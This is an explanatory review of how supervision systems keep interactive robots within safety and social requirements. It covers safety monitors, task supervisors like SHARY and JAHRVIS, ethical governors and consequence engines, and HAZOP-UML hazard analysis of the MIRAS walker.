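# Supervision systems for human-robot interaction: keeping a robot's behaviour within safety and social requirements

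## What a supervision system for an interactive robot does

A supervision system for human-robot interaction, or supervisor for short, checks a robot's behaviour while the robot works with people and can change or stop that behaviour. The robot may be passing tools to a mechanic, serving drinks or moving a patient's leg in rehabilitation. Factories long managed without much supervision of this sort. They put industrial robots behind fences and let people near them only for maintenance, with the robot switched off, as Giuliani, Lenz and colleagues recall in *Design Principles for Safety in Human-Robot Interaction*. Without the fence, a supervisor has to distinguish harmless movements near a person from dangerous ones in time to act.

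Four kinds of supervisor do this. A task supervisor is a program that runs the shared task step by step and tracks both the person's part and the robot's. A safety monitor is a separate, usually simple component that reads a few variables, such as distance and speed, and overrides the main controller when the robot is about to break a safety rule. A language-model guard checks plans or scenes against written rules, using a language model or a vision-language model that also takes in images. A human supervisor approves, corrects or stops the robot's actions, on site or remotely. One robot can have all four, and their decisions may conflict.

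### Requirements set for people's sake

A supervision system checks the robot's behaviour against human-facing requirements, which are conditions that designers set for the sake of the people around the robot. Some of these requirements are much easier for a machine to check than others.

Physical requirements limit speed, force and distance. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026), a safety monitor for robots that share a workspace with people, uses only four numbers to state them: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. Sensors can measure all of these directly, though not perfectly. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger et al., 2023) also counts posture and muscular load as physical matters, because a robot that never strikes anyone can still keep a worker in a harmful position all day.

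Interactional requirements concern the joint activity, and are that the person is paying attention and knows what the robot will do next. Because no sensor measures what someone knows, the planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) estimates it from what the person could have observed. When the person's beliefs differ from the facts in a way that affects the task, the planner adds an act of communication to the plan. For example, if the robot moved a cup needed for the task while the person was looking away, it would tell them.

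Social and ethical requirements cover privacy, distress and consent. It is hard to infer from a person's behaviour whether these requirements are met, because someone who is silent may be content, afraid or just polite. Often the only good way to check is to ask the person.

These groups overlap. A sudden robot movement can startle someone into an involuntary jerk, so a psychological effect becomes a physical hazard. Hamad and colleagues describe a controller that keeps the probability of such a jerk within a chosen range, based on experiments that recorded how often people jerked at various robot speeds and distances. The controller has to measure only speed and distance, not fear. However, its limits fit the people in the experiments, and those people got used to the robot quickly, so a limit suited to a newcomer may be needlessly strict an hour later.

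### A cup of coffee, from requirement to safe state

Suppose a robot brings hot coffee to a person in an armchair. For each requirement, the designer has to find an observable variable, which the supervisor can read or compute from sensors, and a check on that variable. The designer also has to find an intervention, by which the supervisor changes what the robot does, and a safe state, in which the robot can remain without endangering anyone.

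| Requirement | Observable variable | Check | Intervention | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: the arm does not strike the person | Distance and arm speed, measured | Is the speed within the limit for this distance? | Slow down, then stop | Arm at rest clear of the person, cup upright |
| Physical: the cup does not fall | Pull on the cup, measured at the robot's wrist | Is the pull strong enough to indicate a firm hold? | Block the command to open the gripper | Cup upright in the closed gripper |
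| Interactional: the person is ready | Head direction and reaching hand, measured; readiness, inferred | Are there signs of attention? | Wait, or ask | Arm drawn back, cup upright |
| Social: the person wants the coffee and is at ease | Words and expression, recorded; wish and distress, inferred | Has the person refused or shown distress? | Ask, or withdraw the offer | Cup on a side table, robot at a distance |

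*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun et al., 2020) divides the handover into two phases at the moment the receiver's hand first touches the object. Before that moment, the main physical concern is the moving arm. The designer writes the rule for it as a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold. Whenever a hand is within a certain distance, the arm must not exceed a very low speed.

The supervisor has to act before contact, while the distance between the arm and the person's hand is still at least as large as the amount it will shrink before the arm stops. If the arm moves at speed v, the monitor takes time t to react, the brakes slow the arm at rate a, and the hand approaches at speed u, that amount is vt + v²/2a + u(t + v/a). For illustration, an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a hand speed of 1 metre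 per second give a distance of 40 centimetres, of which the person's movement accounts for 30.

A cruder invariant, "no hand within 40 centimetres", would also prevent collisions, but it would prevent the handover too, since nobody can take a cup without touching it. Permissiveness is how much useful behaviour a supervisor still allows, and the cruder rule has too little of it. LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory that develops methods for computing safety rules, specifies permissiveness alongside safety. This is sensible because a robot that never moves satisfies almost any safety rule.

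Rashid's monitor illustrates every step from reading to intervention. It first classifies the distance as safe, warning or danger. Excessive speed raises a safe reading to warning, excessive contact force raises it to danger, and an emergency signal overrides everything else. The possible interventions are to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. Each level permits some of these, and the program selects the mildest one permitted. Rashid proved by computer that the program always makes this choice and never lets the robot carry on unrestricted outside the safe level. The proof takes the readings and thresholds as given, so it does not cover the sensors or the choice of thresholds. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

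Once the person touches the cup, the robot has to decide when to let go. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) used a common rule with 68 people who were new to their robot. The gripper opened when the person pulled with at least 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object, or else 10 seconds after the robot asked the person to take the object. Many people pulled as expected, but others held the object and waited, and some told the robot to release it. Twenty-seven participants switched between pulling and merely holding over repeated handovers, so for at least that many people, inferring readiness from the measured pull sometimes failed.

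The 10-second release did no harm in that experiment because the object stayed on the gripper's wide base. If an ordinary gripper released a full cup of hot coffee after 10 seconds, the coffee could spill into someone's lap.

Stopping can leave a robot in a state where it cannot remain for long, as when an arm freezes with the coffee above someone's knees. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, gives a more serious case, in which a robot presses a person against an object and then shuts down, leaving the person trapped. With the coffee, it may be better to end with what Ortenzi and colleagues call an indirect handover, in which the robot sets the cup on a table and the person picks it up when it suits them.

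### Where supervisors sit in the robot

Robot software is often layered. In the classical arrangement Masson describes, a decisional layer computes a plan, an executive layer turns the plan into a sequence of tasks, and a functional layer reads sensors, computes trajectories and drives the motors. A supervisor can attach to any of these layers or be separate from all of them.

A supervisor can check a robot's plan and reject a bad one before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a language-model guard that starts from the designer's written rules and the robot's world model, its stored description of places, objects and people. A language model that receives no input from the user turns these into constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually hold. A conventional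 algorithm then tests the proposed plan against the constraints. For example, if the world model lists a child in the room, a rule against giving hot drinks to children could become a ban on offering the cup to that child.

During task execution, the supervisor takes account of the person's part in the task. The architecture in *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) keeps a separate "mental state" for each participant, a set of facts about the surroundings and about what that participant knows of the goal, the plan and the others' knowledge. SHARY, an earlier task supervisor from LAAS-CNRS, likewise tracked both the robot's and the person's parts of a shared task. Checks at this level can also be simple. In *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026), the driving software and the arm software each have incomplete information about the robot. A monitor therefore combines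 facts such as "the robot has a request to drive" and "the arm is folded", and tests them against invariants before it forwards a command. In the armchair example, such a check could keep the robot from driving off with its arm still stretched towards the person.

At the level of motion, the supervisor works with distances and times. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, added a separate safety system to a wheeled robot for nuclear inspection. Its one rule is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The last level is the hardware stop. Giuliani and colleagues reserve channels for it so that an emergency button can halt the robot at any time. They suggest that a module measuring the loudness of a person's voice could use the same channels to respond to a shout.

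Supervisors at lower levels are faster and simpler but have less context. The stop button works whatever the robot's plan was, but its circuit contains no information about the task. Masson similarly contrasts monitors built into the control software, which can detect and recover from problems in more ways, with independent monitors, which can do less but still work when the main software fails. Hamad and colleagues propose running both kinds of protection together, with emergency braking always on and other safety services, such as a posture check, available when the task or motion planner requests them.

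Independence is a matter of degree, though. The safety system in Safe-ROS runs separately from the navigation software but reads the same laser scan, so if the laser fails to detect a glass table, both use the same faulty data.

### Missed violations and needless interventions

A supervisor can make a missed violation, where it fails to act when the robot breaks a requirement, or a needless intervention, where it acts when nothing is wrong. In the coffee example, the supervisor makes the first error if it lets the gripper open on an accidental nudge, and the second if it keeps the gripper shut while the person holds the cup and waits.

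The two errors trade off because the cases the supervisor must tell apart overlap. For example, some nudges are stronger than some people's deliberate pull. Raising the 3-newton threshold means that fewer nudges open the gripper but more people are left tugging at a cup, and lowering it has the opposite effect. The same trade-off applies to distance. Ortenzi and colleagues found that most systems in which a robot takes an object from a person are over-conservative, for instance drawing enlarged boxes around the person's hands and body to allow for noisy perception. A larger box catches more real dangers but also more harmless movements.

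When dangerous handovers are rare, even an accurate check can block more harmless releases than dangerous ones. If one handover in 1,000 is dangerous, a check that blocks 99% of dangerous releases and 1% of harmless ones would block 99 dangerous releases and 999 harmless ones over 100,000 handovers. People who face that many needless refusals have a motive to switch the check off.

Better information can make a robot less likely both to release an object too early and to hold on too long. Ortenzi and colleagues cite work in which a learned classifier distinguishes pulls, pushes, accidental bumps and steady holds, which a single force threshold cannot do. Some trade-off between the two errors remains, and the right balance depends on how harmful each one is. With hot coffee, a few seconds of awkward tugging seems clearly preferable to a spill.

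### Three sources of failure

When the cup does end up on the floor, the cause may lie in three different places, and each calls for a different repair.

The robot may be at fault, for example when a worn gripper lets the cup slip. The supervisor is meant to catch such faults, so detecting the slip in time counts as a success for the supervisor.

The supervisor itself may be at fault, for example because its force sensor drifts, its program contains an error, or the speech recogniser transcribes "not yet" as "yes". Giuliani and colleagues advise designers to expect recognition errors and to build in ways of identifying and compensating for them. A supervisor fault can go unnoticed for months if the robot behaves well.

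The requirement may also be wrong or missing, even when the robot and the supervisor both work as designed. This happened with the participants who waited in Khanna and colleagues' study. The sensor and the gripper worked, but the rule did not fit how those people take things. Formal methods offer little protection against this. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the algorithm in RoboGuard always returns a plan that is safe according to the constraints the language model wrote, but they state that real safety depends on whether those constraints match the designer's understanding. Benjumea and colleagues verified that their safety system meets its 5-centimetre rule, but whether the robot can stop within 5 centimetres depends on its brakes and speed.

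### What different kinds of evidence can show

A prototype on a working robot shows that a design can run, usually in situations its builders chose. Hazard analysis starts earlier. Engineers go through the intended interaction and ask at each step what could happen too late, too strongly or not at all. Masson judges hazard analysis methods systematic but not exhaustive. They are the main defence against missing requirements, but they depend on the analysts' imagination.

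Proofs cover every case within a model, which testing cannot do, but they do not show that the model matches the robot, the room and the person. Benchmark tests run a supervisor through a fixed set of scenes and count both kinds of error. This allows systems to be compared, but a good score on staged scenes may not carry over to a real kitchen. Simulation has the same weakness because, as Masson notes, its results hold only as far as the simulated world represents the real one.

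Only experiments with people could have revealed that some participants held on and waited. But most such experiments are short, and researchers have to keep volunteers out of real danger, so the worst cases rarely occur. Certification shows that an assessor found a product to meet a standard, but it doesn't cover anything the standard leaves out. Field and accident records cover what happened in ordinary use, including things nobody thought to test. They seldom show how many hours passed without incident for each accident, or how often a supervisor stepped in without anyone recording it.

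## Prototypes demonstrated on robots

Researchers at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse have built task supervisors since the mid-2000s and run them on real robots. Other groups have built supervisors that block a robot's actions on ethical grounds. Most of the evidence for both comes from demonstrations, so it matters a great deal who interacted with the robot and what they already knew about it.

### Rackham and its visitors

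Rackham was a guide robot at the Space City museum in Toulouse. Its first supervisor moved among a fixed set of states as events came in, and LAAS replaced it because it left too little room for new abilities. The new supervisor follows joint intention theory, an account of teamwork from research on artificial agents. Clodic, Alami and colleagues set out the theory's conditions in *A study of interaction between dialog and decision*. Partners share a goal as long as they all believe it is still open and all want to achieve it. They must keep to it until they know it is achieved, out of reach or no longer relevant, and a partner who reaches one of these conclusions must tell the others.

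The supervisor represents Rackham and everyone who comes near it as agents. For each agent, it records which kinds of task the agent can do and whether the agent is committed to the current task. Every joint task has a PRETASK step, in which Rackham asks the visitor whether they want a tour. INTASK is the tour itself, and POSTTASK lets everyone involved know that it is over. CHECKTASK monitors whether the visitor is still taking part.

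The monitors can classify a task as unachieved, achieved, impossible, irrelevant or stopped. If a visitor leaves in the middle of a tour, the supervisor can use this classification to send the robot to look for someone else. A guide robot with a fixed script would continue the tour without the visitor.

LAAS ran this supervisor at the museum for four days, about an hour a day. Rackham spent a quarter of that time looking for visitors and the rest guiding them, for a total of about three hours of tours. The visitors were unrehearsed members of the public, unlike the participants in many later demonstrations. However, hours of operation don't measure how often CHECKTASK was wrong. Judging that would require counting the visitors who left without the robot detecting it and those the robot abandoned while they were still listening.

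### SHARY and the communication around each action

When a robot hands someone a bottle, the person may turn round, walk away or grab the bottle while the arm is still moving. A scripted robot stretches out its arm, waits and pulls it back regardless. *Supervision and Motion Planning for a Mobile Manipulator Interacting with Humans* (Sisbot, Clodic and colleagues, 2008) describes how SHARY responds to such behaviour on Jido, a wheeled robot with an arm.

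SHARY accompanies each joint task with communication acts, which the partners perform in words or through movement. Either partner can propose a task, propose or change a plan, announce the start or the end, cancel, or give up because the task has become impossible. A "communication scheme" lists which acts the supervisor should expect from the person at each point and how the robot should respond. For example, if the person suspends a joint task while Jido is carrying it out, Jido confirms and pauses until the person resumes. Jido also confirms if the person gives up or ends the task.

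People rarely announce such things, so SHARY infers them. During a handover, it runs two monitoring tasks while the arm moves. One checks that the person is facing the robot, and SHARY can interrupt the arm if the person looks away. The other checks that the person's hand stays extended. Clodic and colleagues treat pulling the hand back as an unspoken "cancel".

For the demonstration, Jido waited until someone stopped nearby, then drove up and asked whether the person wanted the bottle. It had no speech recognition yet, so SHARY treated staying in front of the robot as a yes. Jido then went to fetch the bottle. Grasping was not reliable enough, so Jido held its arm ready for up to 30 seconds while someone placed the bottle in the gripper. When Jido returned and extended its arm, the person took the bottle before the arm had finished moving. SHARY treated this as the end of the task, and Jido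 went back to its waiting place.

The researchers also withheld the bottle on purpose. SHARY classified the pick-up as impossible, but it could not simply abandon a joint task, so Jido drove back to the person, apologised and then left.

These runs show that the program can follow a task that succeeds and one that fails in a way its builders had prepared for. Its inferences about the person are less reliable. Someone who stays put after the robot asks a question may be agreeing, but may also be puzzled or waiting for the robot to move out of the way. Someone may also pull back a hand just to scratch their nose. Measuring how often SHARY makes such mistakes would require experiments with people who have never seen the robot, which Sisbot and colleagues left for later.

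A supervisor also has to decide which changes of plan concern the person. Clodic and colleagues divide plans into a public part, which the robot must negotiate, and a private part, which it need not mention. If Jido meets Luis in the corridor while carrying a cola to his office, it offers him the can there because that is better than the old plan, even though the old plan would still work. Luis may refuse. If the café has run out of cola and the restaurant next door has some, Jido can go there without telling Luis, since he never specified where to get it.

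SHARY handles comfort mostly through the motion planner it calls. For each possible handover point around the person, the planner computes one penalty that rises as the object comes closer, another for how far the person would have to turn to see it, and a third for how awkward it would be to reach. It then picks the point with the lowest weighted sum. Distance and comfort conflict here because an object that is far away is safe but hard to take.

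In *Artificial cognition for social human–robot interaction*, Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues (2017) connect SHARY to a central knowledge base that stores facts such as "the book is on the table" and draws inferences whenever a fact changes. With about 100 categories and 200 individual items, one round of inference took around 100 milliseconds, and seemingly simple additions could make it much slower. In the coffee example above, the arm and hand approached each other at 1.5 metres per second, so they would move 15 centimetres closer during one round. Checks that use the knowledge base suit questions like "does she still want the bottle?", but they are too slow to be the only protection against a collision.

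### JAHRVIS and the shared plan

Mayima, Clodic and Alami (2022) observe in *JAHRVIS, a Supervision System for Human-Robot Collaboration* that most supervisors are either scripts or programs for one particular task. They designed JAHRVIS to handle different tasks with the same mechanisms and published the code, so other laboratories can try it with their own participants and tasks.

JAHRVIS works from a shared plan, which contains the person's actions as well as the robot's. LAAS's *WP4 Joint Action Planning and Execution*, which lists requirements for supervisors, warns that the person may have a somewhat different plan in mind. It also recommends leaving some decisions open until the task is under way, such as the order of steps or who does a step that either partner could do. If a plan for laying a table assigns every fork in advance, for example, the person's picking up a fork assigned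 to the robot counts as an error, even though it helps.

LAAS's software keeps a separate store of facts for each person, which it fills by computing what that person can see from where they are. If a box hides a screwdriver from a worker, the software records the screwdriver's location in the robot's store but not in the worker's. The software also recognises actions from their effects. If a cup that was on the table is now in someone's hand, the software records that the person picked it up, even if no camera captured the movement.

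In *Endowing the Robot with the Abilities to Control and Evaluate its Contribution*, the thesis that presents JAHRVIS, Mayima writes that the system uses shared plans, the person's mental state, the state of the surroundings and the person's actions to react when something goes wrong. Together they can narrow down why an expected action has not happened, which a timer could not do. For example, if the worker has not fetched the screwdriver because they don't know where it is, the robot should tell them. If somebody has taken the screwdriver away, the partners need a new plan, and if the worker is busy with another step, the robot can just wait.

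Mayima ran JAHRVIS on robots in several collaborative and service tasks. LAAS has since demonstrated a system that recognises which shared task a person is engaged in, using a kitchen scenario, and another that resolves uncertainty about what a customer wants, in a simulated shop. The estimates of what people know remain error-prone because they are based on what a person could have seen, and a worker can look straight at a screwdriver without noticing it.

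### A running score for the interaction

An interaction can go badly even when every step of the task succeeds. *Toward a Robot Computing an Online Estimation of the Quality* (2020) introduced a score called quality of interaction, which a robot computes while it works with someone, and JAHRVIS includes such a score. Some of the score's metrics measure the person's engagement, and others measure how effectively the task is progressing.

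The metrics have different units, so the program first converts each to a value between −1 and 1. The conversion depends on whether the metric has a known minimum and maximum, and on whether the designer lets it raise the score, lower it, or both.

The fraction r = (x − b₁)/(b₂ − b₁) scales a metric x with known limits from 0 at its worse limit, b₁, to 1 at its better limit, b₂. A metric such as waiting time has no upper limit, so the designers use an S-shaped curve, choosing its midpoint th and a shape parameter k. The standard logistic curve, S = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − th))), is one such curve. With a negative k, a longer wait gives a lower value.

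| Effect of the metric on the score | Known limits | No upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Can raise or lower it (−1 to 1) | 2r − 1 | 2S − 1 |
| Can only raise it (0 to 1) | r | S |
| Can only lower it (−1 to 0) | r − 1 | S − 1 |

The program then combines the scaled values using weights. In an invented example, a robot that gives directions uses a weighted average. The visitor looks at the robot 75% of the time, which scales to 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The visitor takes 6 seconds to answer a question, which scales to about −0.46 with a midpoint of 4 seconds and k = −0.5. Two of four steps are complete, which counts as 0.5 because the designer has decided that progress can only raise the score. If attention has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, the score is (2 × 0.5 − 0.46 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.26.

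If attention instead has a weight of 1 and answering time a weight of 3, the same visitor gets (0.5 − 3 × 0.46 + 0.5)/5, or about −0.08. The score now rates the interaction as mildly bad instead of mildly good, although the visitor's behaviour hasn't changed. The weights in the actual score came from its designers' intuition about how much each metric matters for the task, and from a set of test experiments. That is a reasonable way to start, but it means that zero has no fixed meaning and that scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

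The designers demonstrated the measure on an entertainment robot giving directions in a shopping mall. Scores differed significantly between a fully compliant person, one who was confused by the course of events, and one who did not cooperate, so the measure can distinguish very different behaviours. Most visitors to a mall would fall between these types, and polite people may look attentive while they are confused. Testing whether the score matches how people experience the interaction would require asking them and comparing their answers with the score.

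The robot also does not yet act on a low score; Mayima leaves that to future work. A low score alone does not determine the right intervention, because a confused visitor may need a second explanation, which would only annoy someone who wants to leave.

### Simulating each option before acting

LAAS's supervisors check whether a joint task is on course. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, asked whether a supervisor could make a robot protect someone from a danger unrelated to its task. They built a "consequence engine" that simulates each of the robot's possible actions, and what people nearby would do meanwhile, before the robot acts.

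In one example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot can go left, go straight on, go right or stand still. The engine rates the outcome of each action for the robot and the person, with 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the robot stands still or goes left, it gets 0 and the person gets 10. If it goes straight on, both get 10. If it goes right, it bumps into the person before the person reaches the hole, and both get 4.

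If all options are equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the option least dangerous to the person, which here is the collision. A safety invariant that keeps the robot away from people would rule out this collision, the only action that helps the person.

Winfield and colleagues tried this with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks standing in for people. The hole existed only in software. A motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulation. The engine started a new round of simulation every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each round could cover about 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 different actions. In those 10 seconds a stand-in moved 70 centimetres, which a walking person covers in about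 half a second.

Because it had so many options, the robot used a weighted score instead of the simple ratings. One term favoured moving towards the robot's own destination, and a stronger one favoured moving towards any stand-in that the simulation showed to be in danger.

The robot always avoided the hole when it was alone. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it every time and then went on to its own destination. But even if a robot succeeds in 30 runs out of 30, for example, its true failure rate could be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

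The results were much worse with two stand-ins. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs (19 runs), both in 9% (3 runs), and neither in the remaining 14. Winfield and colleagues describe a run in which the engine gave neither stand-in priority, so the robot tried to reach both at once, reached neither in time, and turned back towards its destination.

The experimenters attribute the successful rescues to noise. The stand-ins never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier and the robot set off in that direction. The dithering results from the engine's design, which has it start afresh every half second without committing to its earlier choice. A robot that picked one stand-in at random and stuck with it would probably have saved more of them.

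Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that a computer could check every possible course of events on a five-by-five grid. They proved that a person in danger never falls into the hole if the robot has a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because in some situations the hole lies between the robot and the person. The proof depends partly on the set-up. Whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole happened to block the robot's way to one of them, so the robot never faced the choice that had caused the dithering.

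Later versions of the engine ran on humanoid robots. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the engine on these robots simulated only a sample of the options and relied on simplifying assumptions about where people are heading. In one experiment, two humanoids played a game with two response buttons, with one robot standing in for a person. When that robot headed for the wrong button, the other waved its arms and pointed out the right one. The predictions alone do not make a robot helpful, since a robot programmed to make its partner lose could use the same ones.

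Robots played the people in all these trials, as the summary in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) also makes clear. With robot stand-ins, researchers can stage real failures, which would be unacceptable with volunteers. But the e-pucks drove straight on until their sensors detected an obstacle, so they were far easier to predict than a person, who might stop, shout or step around the robot and into the hole.

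### The ethical governor, from weapons to care

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier efforts to equip real robots with moral principles, one of them Winfield's own. They classed the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, as simulation. Arkin's "ethical governor" was a supervisor for armed military robots. It compared each proposed use of lethal force with constraints from international humanitarian law. Its only output was permission to fire, which it gave if the proposal met the constraints.

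*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) adapted this design to therapy sessions for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles and look blank whatever they feel. Caregivers may misread them or treat them with less respect. The robot would sit in on the sessions and step in when someone's dignity was at risk.

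A robot can intervene in a conversation in many ways, so a yes-or-no output is not enough. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules. The governor turns readings from microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat into statements such as "the patient's voice is over the threshold". It checks these against the rules and selects an intervention for each rule someone has broken.

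Shim and Arkin took six rules from clinical manuals and related literature. Four prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and being too quiet. The other two require that the patient stay until the end of the session and that everyone be safe. To detect yelling, the governor measures the patient's average loudness in the first minutes and reacts when the voice stays a set amount above that average for a set time. To detect interruptions, it looks for moments when the patient talks over the caregiver, ignoring brief signs of listening such as "uh-huh". The governor also waits a set time before reacting to an empty seat, because the seat sensor can fail to detect a patient who shifts in the chair.

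The thresholds trade missed violations against needless interventions, and Shim and Arkin planned to set them by experiment. A larger problem is that all the rules except the safety rule apply to the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who insults a patient or talks over them breaks none of these five rules, although the project set out to protect patients from stigma. The rule about quietness is also risky for these patients, because Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice.

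In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim reports evaluating the governor by showing people aged 60 or older videos of simulated interventions and asking them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately. Such interviews can reveal rules that people find rude or intrusive, which sensor tests cannot. However, watching a robot correct someone else is easier than being corrected by it in front of one's caregiver. Pettinati and Arkin (2018) later moved closer to the original aim in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, with a model that identifies problems in the patient-caregiver relationship and then chooses an intervention.

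### The subsystem that DREAM did not build

DREAM, a European project, developed robots for therapy with autistic children. Its plan included a self-monitoring subsystem that would check the robot's decisions and block any that could distress or harm a child. When the subsystem was due in 2019, the team delivered a white paper instead. The paper, *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system*, concludes that the technology was not mature enough to build such a subsystem and describes what was missing.

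The subsystem would first have to recognise what a child feels and intends, and detect when the situation changes. Speech recognition worked poorly for young children. Emotion-recognition programs had been trained mostly on acted emotions, so they missed subtler everyday expressions.

The robot would also need to reason about what people know and want, how its actions affect them, and the therapy itself. The white paper's example is exposure therapy, in which a patient with a phobia faces the feared thing in gradually stronger forms. A supervisor that blocks everything distressing would block this treatment. Looking 10 seconds ahead, as the consequence engine does, would not help, because the relief that justifies the distress may take weeks to appear.

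A supervisor also needs suitable ways to intervene. The robot would have to find tactful words, show concern and, if a child disclosed abuse, perhaps contact someone outside the room. Popular robots such as Nao and Pepper cannot move their faces, so people can misread them more easily. The DREAM team considered this problem almost solved for synthetic voices.

Parts of this list are out of date. In 2019 the team described the best available way of handling a worrying disclosure as crude keyword spotting, but language models can now apply written rules to a whole conversation. Better language processing does not remove the gap between acted and real emotion, or the lack of agreement on when a robot should pass on a child's secret.

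DREAM kept the robot under the control of a therapist, who could override any action before the robot carried it out. The team also considered a robot that works alone and calls a person only when it faces an ethical decision. This would take less of the therapist's time, but the robot would have to recognise such decisions, which requires much of the perception and reasoning that the team had found missing.

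## Hazard analysis before a robot meets people

SHARY could apologise for a missing bottle because its builders had anticipated that problem. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to anticipate such problems before building a robot, and so to work out what its supervision system must detect.

### Guide words

The process industries, such as chemical manufacturing, have used a method of this kind, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), since the 1970s. A team combines each parameter of a process, such as temperature or flow, with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to identify deviations from what the designers intended. For example, "flow" with "reverse" means that the product runs backwards through the pipe. The team then looks for each deviation's causes, consequences and safeguards.

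A robot that helps someone out of a chair has no ready-made list of parameters for hazard analysis. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes the parameters from Unified Modeling Language (UML) diagrams, which many engineers already draw at the start of a software project.

The analysts begin by describing each task as a use case, with the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. Next they draw sequence diagrams, which show the messages between person and robot in order. A message can be a spoken word, the press of a button or a push on a handle. They can also draw a state machine, which shows the robot's operating modes and the events that switch it between them.

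They then combine each element with the guide words that suit it. Guiochet uses six guide words for conditions, and the table applies them to the condition "the robot is in front of the patient". The deviation for "no" is Guiochet's own, and the others are illustrations.

| Guide word | Meaning for a condition | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not check the condition | The patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position |
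| Other than | The check gives the wrong answer | The robot stands to one side but registers that it is in front |
| As well as | The check is right, but something unexpected is also true | The robot is in front of the patient, and so is a footstool |
| Part of | The robot checks only part of the condition | The distance is right, but the robot faces the wrong way |
| Early | The check comes too soon | The robot rolls back a little after the check |
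| Late | The check comes too late | The patient is already rising when the robot checks |

For each message, the analysts consider its order, timing, sender, receiver, content, and any attached condition. For instance, a patient might push on the handles before the robot is ready, or push much harder than the designers expected.

### The walking aid MIRAS

MIRAS is a robotic wheeled walker with a motorised base and a moving handlebar. Its developers designed it for people in elderly care centres who have trouble with walking and orientation. It helps them stand up, walk and sit down, and it monitors their heartbeat and fatigue.

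The standing-up task has nine conditions. Before it starts, the patient must be sitting, the robot must be in front of the patient and waiting for the standing-up operation, and the battery must hold enough charge to help the patient up and back down. Throughout the task, the patient must hold both handles, the robot must stay in standing-up mode, and the patient's physiological readings must be acceptable. At the end, the patient must be standing and the robot must be in a mode in which it yields to the patient's push. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations.

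The analyst gives each deviation a row in a table and records its effects on the task and in the real world, its severity, its possible causes and a recommendation. One such deviation is that the robot is not in front of the patient. The patient may then strain to get up without proper support and fall, which Guiochet classes as catastrophic.

Guiochet prints two such rows for the battery. In the "no" row, the charge is too low but the robot starts lifting, then stops partway. The patient loses balance or falls, most probably back onto the seat. The cause could be a hardware or software fault or a specification mistake. The analyst recommends working out the worst-case power consumption in advance and using the lower bound of the estimated charge. In the "other than" row, the battery has enough charge but the robot registers it as low and does not start. This confuses the patient, and the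 analyst assigns no severity and makes no recommendation.

A supervisor can miss a violation or intervene needlessly, and these rows cover both errors. The errors affect each other, because a robot that relies on the lower bound will refuse more often when the battery is fine, and neither row records this effect.

The analyst finishes with a list of hazards, a list of recommendations and a list of assumptions for doctors or engineers to confirm.

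### What three projects found

Guiochet reports results from MIRAS and from two European projects on mobile robots with arms that work near people in factories.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered in use cases | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Deviations considered in messages | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Deviations to which the analyst gave a concrete interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
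| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

In MIRAS, the analyst also considered 215 deviations in the state machine, which led to recommendations but revealed no new hazards. In each project, one analyst did most of the work, a trained colleague revised it, and experts then checked the results. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time.

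The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted 45% of the deviations considered, and the later SAPHARI analyst 6%, although the two robots were similar. The SAPHARI analysis still found more hazards. The tasks differed, and the SAPHARI analyst may have skipped deviations that led to hazards already on the list, but the gap suggests that the analysis depends heavily on who does it.

For MIRAS, a safety analyst and robotics experts also looked for hazards in a workshop, a method called preliminary hazard analysis. They found 6 of the 16 hazards on the HAZOP-UML list and no others. They missed, for example, the hazard that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The HAZOP-UML analyst came across this hazard only once among about 1,200 deviations, so a single oversight could have left it off the list. The comparison shows that HAZOP-UML can find more hazards than a workshop, but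 nobody had a record of real accidents to check either list against.

Several of the 16 hazards concern the supervisor itself. The patient may fall without an alarm, the robot may keep moving after it has detected a problem, and false alarms may be frequent. Designers who think of a supervisor only as protection could easily overlook these hazards.

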